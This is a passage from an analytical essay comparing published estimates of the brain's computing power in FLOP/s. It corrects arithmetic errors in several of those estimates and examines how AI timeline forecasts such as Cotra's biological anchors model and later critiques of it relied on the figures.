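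Freitas and Bostrom convert signals to operations differently. From the same 10^14 signals per second, Freitas would get 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second and Bostrom 5 × 10^14, a 320-fold difference that better counts of synapses or spikes cannot remove. Freitas's conversion is harder to defend because it assumes that one operation on a 64-bit number can do the work of 64 signals, though these may arrive at different synapses with different weights. A computer would normally need at least one addition for each signal. Bostrom's figure of five operations per signal is within the 1 to 100 FLOPs that Carlsmith allows.

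Bostrom regarded 10^17 as close to an upper limit, because it assumes that every signal matters separately. Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10^14, is a thousand times lower, and Bostrom attributed the gap to redundancy among neurons. He expected the cortex to be at least as redundant as the retina, since evolution has probably optimised a simple task like detecting edges more thoroughly than higher thought.

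Redundancy explains less of this gap than Bostrom thought, though it may be real. His firing rate of 100 signals per second accounts for two of the three orders of magnitude. With an average of one signal per second, his calculation gives 2.5 × 10^15, only 25 times Moravec's figure.

### How much inputs and units can change

Other authors' biological figures vary at least as much. Mead's figure of 10^16 synapses is 1,000 times Freitas's 10^13. Firing rates range from Carlsmith's lower figure of 0.1 per second to the 1,000 that Malickas allowed. His estimate runs from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second because he left open whether a neuron has 100 or 10,000 synapses and whether it fires 100 or 1,000 times per second.

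Nobody combines all the lowest figures or all the highest. Estimates of the number of signals per second range from 10^13, at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, to 10^18, at the top of Malickas's. Differences in biological inputs can therefore account for about five orders of magnitude among estimates based on synapses. Using only the figures that Carlsmith considers reasonable reduces this to two orders of magnitude.

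Changing the unit can raise or lower an estimate by up to about three orders of magnitude. AI Impacts' conversion from TEPS works out to about 530 FLOPs for each signal at a synapse, while the simplest models use one. The energy limit similarly depends on how many bits each operation erases. It is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erases one bit, but Carlsmith cites a 2011 calculation that even an efficient digital circuit erases about 512 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. A computer built from such circuits and running on the brain's power could do only about 10^19 multiplications per second.

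Some conversions matter much less. Moravec gave his estimate as 100 million MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Grace converted it with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

An MFLOPS is a million FLOP/s, so the result is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Treating each instruction as one FLOP would give 10^14, about three times as much.

### When several estimates agree

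Several well-known estimates are close to 10^16 operations per second, but they assume different synapse counts and signal rates, so their similarity may not confirm the figure. Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 signals per second. Mead used the same rate with 10^16 synapses. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate used 10^14 connections and 200 signals per second, and the computer scientist Alan Dix used 10^14 synapses and 100 signals per second in 2005.

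Merkle, Mead, Kurzweil and Dix used synapse counts that differ by a factor of 100 and firing rates that differ by a factor of 20. Their results agree partly because those who assumed fewer synapses happened to assume higher rates, and partly because Mead's multiplication is wrong. If all four had used one signal per second, Merkle would have got 10^15, Mead 10^16, and Kurzweil and Dix 10^14.

Even if all four authors agreed on the inputs, their estimates could still be wrong, because they all count one operation per signal. If dendrites require 1,000 operations per signal, all four methods give results a thousand times too low for the same inputs. If a program can replace large groups of neurons, the results are all too high. Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this kind, from Merkle's in 1989 to one by the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017, and another would add little.

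Agreement between estimates is better evidence when their methods don't share an assumption. Merkle's calculation from the brain's energy use gave 2 × 10^15 signals per second without assuming a firing rate, so it is a partial check on the number of signals, but not on how many operations each signal needs. Moravec and Drexler avoided that question by starting from what programs can do, and their results, 10^14 and at most 10^15, fall within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17. This gives the range some support, but it covers a factor of 10,000, and both Moravec and Drexler had to guess how the work of one part of the brain compares with that of the whole.

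### Mistakes in the arithmetic

Carlsmith noticed that two published figures don't follow from their own inputs. They are Mead's figure and the one for a spiking network in Sandberg and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute report. Repeating the calculations reveals several more such figures.

| Estimate | Published figure per second | Figure its inputs give | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
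| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10^17 | 10 times too low |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | 10^19 | 10 times too low |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10^21 | 10 times too high |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1,000 times too low |
| Seitz, in Sandberg and Bostrom's list | 2 × 10^12 | At least 2 × 10^16 | At least 10,000 times too low |
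| Sandberg, energy limit | 1.6 × 10^22 | 7 × 10^21 | 2.4 times too high |

Mead may have written down the wrong number of synapses. A year earlier, Merkle had published almost the same calculation with 10^15 synapses, and with that number Mead's answer is correct.

The undated estimate by Seitz assumes 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 shared synapses per neuron and 40 signals per second. Multiplying 50 billion by 40 gives the published figure of 2 × 10^12, so the calculation seems to have left out the synapses. The table's corrected figure accounts for two neurons sharing each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom's entry for the Hodgkin–Huxley model also lists 1.12 × 10^28 bits of memory. Its inputs give 1.12 × 10^17, and multiplying by the number of neurons twice produces the printed figure.

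Copying estimates from one source to another introduces further discrepancies. Sandberg and Bostrom list Tuszynski's estimate as 10^28 FLOP/s and Thagard's as 10^23, while Carlsmith gives both as 10^21. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which Thagard says that "a billion times 100 billion" is 10^17, but the product is 10^20. Sandberg and Bostrom also list Freitas's estimate as 10^14 bits per second but omit his conversion to 10^12 FLOP/s.

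Anyone with a calculator could have found most of these mistakes, and several have been in print since 2008. People who reused the figures evidently didn't always check them. For example, AI Impacts repeated the 10^18 figure for a spiking network, and Grace used it in her own calculations. A careful reviewer might have helped, though Mead's paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

Correcting the mistakes would still leave most of the disagreement. A tenfold error accounts for one of the 16 orders of magnitude. Moving from a spiking network to a model that includes the brain's chemistry adds six, even after the spiking network's figure is corrected. An estimate can also be badly wrong because of its inputs. Kurzweil multiplied correctly in 1999, but the firing rate he used was probably at least 200 times too high.

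### AI Impacts' two ranges

The larger mistakes and copying problems matter most at the ends of AI Impacts' range. The lowest figure in the list it reprints is 10^12, the bottom of an estimate Merkle made from the retina, and the next lowest is Seitz's 2 × 10^12. Correcting Seitz's figure would therefore leave the bottom of the range unchanged. The top is less secure because it depends on Tuszynski's estimate alone. If Carlsmith's version of that estimate is right, the highest figure on the page is the 10^25 for an emulation that includes the brain's chemistry, and the range shrinks by three orders of magnitude.

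AI Impacts also gives a narrower range, 10^13.5 to 10^25, on its page about the cost of human-level hardware. That page refers to the one with the wider range but doesn't explain the difference. The narrower range probably comes from Grace's blog post of April 2015, which compared the estimates by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. The lowest figure in the post was 3 × 10^13, or about 10^13.5, which Grace converted from Moravec's estimate, and the highest was 10^25.

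AI Impacts (2015) published the page with the wider range in July and included Sandberg and Bostrom's whole list. The two ranges differ by 4.5 orders of magnitude because they cover different sets of estimates. Neither range is a statistical margin of error, and there is no particular reason to think the middle of either one is right.

### The main estimates compared

The table groups the main estimates by the question they address. "Capacity" refers to estimates of how much the brain itself processes, without specifying what a computer would have to do. Results are given as published, including those with mistakes.

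| Question | Estimate | Method | Unit | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Freitas, 1996 | Synapse count | FLOP, one per 64 bits | 10^12 |
| Capacity | Merkle, 1989 | Energy per signal | Synapse operations | 2 × 10^15 |
| Capacity | Mead, 1990 | Synapse count | Operations | 10^16 |
| Capacity | Martins and colleagues, 2012 | Synapse count by type of neuron | Bits | 5.5 × 10^16 |
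| Capacity | Dettmers, 2015 | Comparison with artificial networks, including dendrites | FLOP | 10^21 |
| Capacity | Tuszynski, 2006 | Count of microtubule units | FLOP | 10^21 or 10^28 |
| Communication | AI Impacts, 2015 | Synapse count | Traversed edges | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Capacity | AI Impacts, 2015 | Conversion from TEPS | FLOP | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Performance | Moravec, 1998 | Scaling up from the retina | Instructions | 10^14 |
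| Performance | Bostrom, 1998 | Synapse count | Operations, one per bit | About 10^17 at most |
| Performance | Drexler, 2019 | Scaling up from AI systems | FLOP | 10^15 at most |
| Performance | Carlsmith, 2020 | Synapse count and neuron models | FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Performance | Carlsmith, 2020 | Scaling up from the visual cortex | FLOP | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Performance | Carlsmith, 2020 | Scaling up from neural networks that model the retina | FLOP | 10^16 to 10^20 |
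| Performance | Carlsmith, 2020 | Energy limit | FLOP, one per erased bit | 7 × 10^21 at most |
| Emulation | Kurzweil, 2005 | Synapse count, including dendrites | Calculations | 10^19 at most |
| Emulation | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Simulation at the three favoured levels | FLOP | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Emulation | Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Simulation at various levels | FLOP | 10^15 to 10^30 |
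| Emulation | Markram, 2018 | Simulation of molecules | FLOP | 4 × 10^29 |

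## How forecasts and later papers use the estimates

Anyone who uses these estimates to forecast when computers will be as capable as people has to choose a figure and combine it with guesses about prices and software. The oldest forecasts assume that the necessary software will exist soon after computers as fast as a brain become affordable.

### Parity forecasts

Moravec supported this assumption with the history of robotics. Vision programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that read printed text had also improved as computers got faster, so he concluded that AI improves about as quickly as researchers get better hardware. His examples stopped at around 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his retina-based estimate for the brain.

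Hans Moravec expected computers that matched the brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Supercomputers would be fast enough earlier, but he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. His hardware forecast was close. The RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is nearly his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second if one instruction counts as one FLOP.

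Grace (2015) used several brain estimates to calculate the year when matching a brain would cost $100 an hour. She estimated that one FLOP/s then cost about $10^-13 an hour and assumed that this price fell tenfold every four years. The last column of the table repeats her calculation with the slower fall that AI Impacts reported in 2017, tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour | Year at the slower rate |
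|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | About 2009 | Already passed |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 | 2025 to 2031 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 | 2045 to 2063 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 | 2085 to 2127 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 | 2115 to 2175 |

Grace's dates span almost 50 years, and at the slower rate the later ones fall well into the next century. Mistakes in the brain estimates also affect the forecast dates. For example, correcting the figure for a spiking network to 10^19 would move Grace's date from 2027 to 2031.

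Forecast dates also depend on what price counts as affordable. Moravec's date was more than ten years later than the one Grace got from his figure, because he assumed the machine had to cost $1,000 and she thought someone would pay about $1 million. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, so it would have been worth buying long before its price fell that far. By 2009, Moravec had changed his forecast to a later date, 20 or 30 years from then.

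The step from hardware to AI is the least certain. Grace described two extremes. If the brain uses simple algorithms, human-level AI might follow almost as soon as researchers have enough computing power to experiment with. If it uses sophisticated, undiscovered ones, no realistic amount of hardware would make up for not knowing them. She thought the truth was probably in between, so parity would make human-level AI more likely around that time but wouldn't determine the date.

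She also pointed out that the argument works in reverse. If we knew that computers had passed the brain's speed and nothing much had happened, we could rule out the idea that hardware is all that matters. This is hard to do because the table puts parity either six years before 2015 or forty years after it.

### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview with Filan that the early forecasters tended to predict human-level AI between 2010 and 2030 because they underestimated how hard it is to find the right program, even with a computer fast enough to run it. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, treats that search as training and estimates how much computing it would take. She used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years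 instead of every 25.

Cotra's model starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. She subtracted about one order of magnitude because a transformative system wouldn't have to do everything a brain does. She then added about two because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. An eye, for example, captures more detail than a camera and takes fewer resources to make. (She admitted that the comparison depends on the measure, since solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves.) These adjustments give an estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s to run the system.

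The next step is to turn running compute into training compute:

training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the system × seconds per training example × number of examples

Larger systems need more examples, and Cotra used trends in machine learning to estimate how many. The length of each example depends on the skill being learned. A prediction of the next word in a text can be checked immediately, but a program that manages a project might have to work for months before anyone can tell how well it did. Cotra therefore did the calculation for short, medium and long examples, and got results from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Even the lowest is equivalent to running the system for 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years.

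These were three of her six "anchors", or biological starting points for the estimate. Another was the total computing done by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution. The estimates from the six anchors spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Cotra weighted each anchor, then combined them with forecasts of spending, computing prices and improvements in algorithms to estimate when someone could afford the training. Her median date was 2053, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 review of the model on Astral Codex Ten.

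Carlsmith's figure is only one of several inputs, and at least one other is much more uncertain. His range spans four orders of magnitude, while the choice between short and long training examples accounts for a range of seven.

### A lifetime of computing

A much simpler calculation assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person does. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to become a capable adult's, then:

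10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the central figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the central figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training runs of 2026, 300 times the central figure and three times the top of the range.

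GPT-4 could not do many jobs that ordinary adults do. Its training is therefore evidence that, with existing methods, training with as much computing as the brain does in a lifetime is not enough to produce an adult's abilities. Developers have already used at least 10^24 FLOP to train a model, so not having reached that amount can no longer explain the remaining gaps between AI systems and people.

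However, exceeding 10^24 FLOP doesn't show that the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain is too low. The training methods might be inefficient. People also start with brains shaped by evolution, and the calculation doesn't count the computing involved in that evolution. Moravec pointed out that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify every connection, but that it could still encode an excellent way of learning.

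A training total also doesn't show how much computing power the trained system needs to run. A language model might need 10^12 FLOP/s to write at the speed of conversation, a thousandth of Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Training it with 10^25 FLOP would take as much computation as running it for about 300,000 years. Because the model gets far more practice than any person, its training total can exceed a human lifetime's computation even though it runs on far less computing power than a brain.

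### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2021 that the computing power needed to build an AI depends on how much its designers understand, so forecasters should not start from the brain. Designers with a good understanding may need only a computer slower than a brain, but if their understanding is poor, even a much faster one may not be enough.

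He was confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain that has to respond quickly can perform only a short sequence of steps, and it compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence, so it can imitate a thousand simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, but a brain can't do a thousand steps at once when each depends on the result of the last. Neurons are also noisy, so exact calculation with them takes more resources.

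This fits with Carlsmith's position that his figure is probably enough and may be more than the minimum. It is a bigger problem for Cotra, who needed an estimate of what training would actually require. Her model allows for better understanding by lowering the requirement each year as algorithms improve, but it treats this improvement mostly as steady progress. Yudkowsky expected a change in methods too large to fit such a trend.

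Alexander answered that no such change had happened by early 2026. He argued that progress since 2020 had come largely from more computing power, and that improvements in algorithms had acted as a multiplier on that power, much as Cotra assumed. He considered the reasoning models that appeared around 2024 important, but not the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. He also defended the anchors, writing that the model's dates barely change if one removes all of them except a human-sized brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days.

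His reply supports Cotra's use of computing power to measure progress. It gives less support for using the brain to estimate how much computing power AI needs to match human abilities, since AI could improve steadily with more computing power and still need much more or much less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

Astral Codex Ten also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did. He had reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s to succeed, people would probably find better ones first. Existing methods then improved faster than Cotra expected, which was enough on its own to make his doubts about her date look justified.

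Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, offered a different defence on his blog, Cold Takes. He pointed to two conclusions that need fewer of the model's assumptions: that AI models would probably reach a size comparable to the brain's for the first time within about a decade, and that, if the trends continued, even the amounts of training compute in the model's very high estimates would probably become affordable this century. These claims still depend on a brain estimate, but an error of one or two orders of magnitude would weaken them only slightly.

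### What went wrong with the date

By 2026, Alexander thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible. He mainly blamed the estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing needed for training. Cotra had assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data suggested about 200%.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computing needed to match an image-recognition program from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 program was an easy task.

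The error matters because it compounds each year. Forecasters multiply the growth in computing power by the improvement in algorithms to get the growth in "effective compute". Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. If growth stayed constant, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

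Moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top raises the requirement ten-thousandfold. If training compute rises in proportion, that delays the forecast date by about seven years at the slower pace and four at the faster one. The delay would be longer in Cotra's model, because larger systems also need more training examples. The same ten-thousandfold difference moves a parity forecast by 40 to 64 years if computing prices fall tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

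In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, published in 2023, and got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but that is a weak test until the event happens. The explanation may also involve more than one parameter. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast to about 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she listed about five changes that made her forecast earlier, and none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

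In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a harsher critic complains that Open Philanthropy seemed to centre its view of timelines on Cotra's estimate as late as 2020, and that such badly founded beliefs controlled funding. The post invites readers to correct this account. In her interview with Filan, Cotra said that the most important question for grants was whether transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Open Philanthropy had already been assuming that it did, and her report supported that view. The median date in the 2050s therefore mattered less to its grants than the critic's account suggests, though an earlier median might still have led it to spend more or act faster.

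Some newer forecasts don't base the computing requirement on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecasters use METR's "time horizons" to estimate the effective compute needed to reach that point. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it.

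Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her January predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative a month later. Forecasters can check predictions like these against measurements of AI capabilities every few months, which they can't do with an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

### How the figures gain authority

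Cotra used Carlsmith's estimate as a probability distribution with a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty. Authors who want a simple unit of computing power tend to use a single figure.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (January 2026), Derek Shiller deferred to Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human-sized mind. In his moderate scenario for 2050, 0.1% of the world's AI computing power would support about 32 million digital minds. The same computing power would support about 325,000 at the high end of Carlsmith's range and 3.2 billion at the low end.

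Shiller keeps some of the caveats. He warns that brains don't do floating-point arithmetic and that any conversion is rough. He also tries smaller benchmarks, including existing language models. But he leaves out Carlsmith's range where he introduces the figure, and he describes 10^15 as the amount "needed" to reproduce the brain's abilities. Carlsmith argued only that it was more likely than not to be enough. A reader who knows the number only from Shiller's paper could mistake it for a minimum.

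In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, from May 2026, Sachin Sharma converts the world's computing power into a number of human brains, counting each brain as 10^16 FLOP/s. He says this figure is in line with "computational-neuroscience reviews", but the only work he cites for it is a 2021 paper by William Levy and Victoria Calvert about how the cortex divides its energy between communication and computation. He also cites Sandberg and Bostrom for his range of 10^15 to 10^17, but of the models they give figures for, only the coarsest falls within that range.

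Sharma is careful in other ways. He calls the figure a yardstick, says the question has no standard answer, and warns readers to trust his counts of brains only to within a factor of ten. That margin is still narrower than Carlsmith's, which is a factor of a hundred either way from the median. Later in the paper, Sharma raises the top of his range to 10^18 without explaining why.

One post on an online forum leaves out almost all of the caveats. It gives 10^13 to 10^28 FLOP/s as "the academic consensus" on the brain, citing Carlsmith's report and AI Impacts' web page in a footnote. The lower figure is the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and the upper one is Tuszynski's, from AI Impacts' list. The post doesn't mention Carlsmith's remark that academic attempts at the question were rare, or AI Impacts' warning about the older estimates.

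The same post misuses Carlsmith's warning about counting a V100's transistors. The writer converts an estimate of the brain's logical operations into FLOP/s by dividing it by 200,000, the factor by which the transistor count overstates the chip's speed. Carlsmith did not claim that this ratio applies to brains. The result is 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The writer treats its agreement with the "consensus" as evidence for it, although the consensus range is wide enough to include almost every published estimate.
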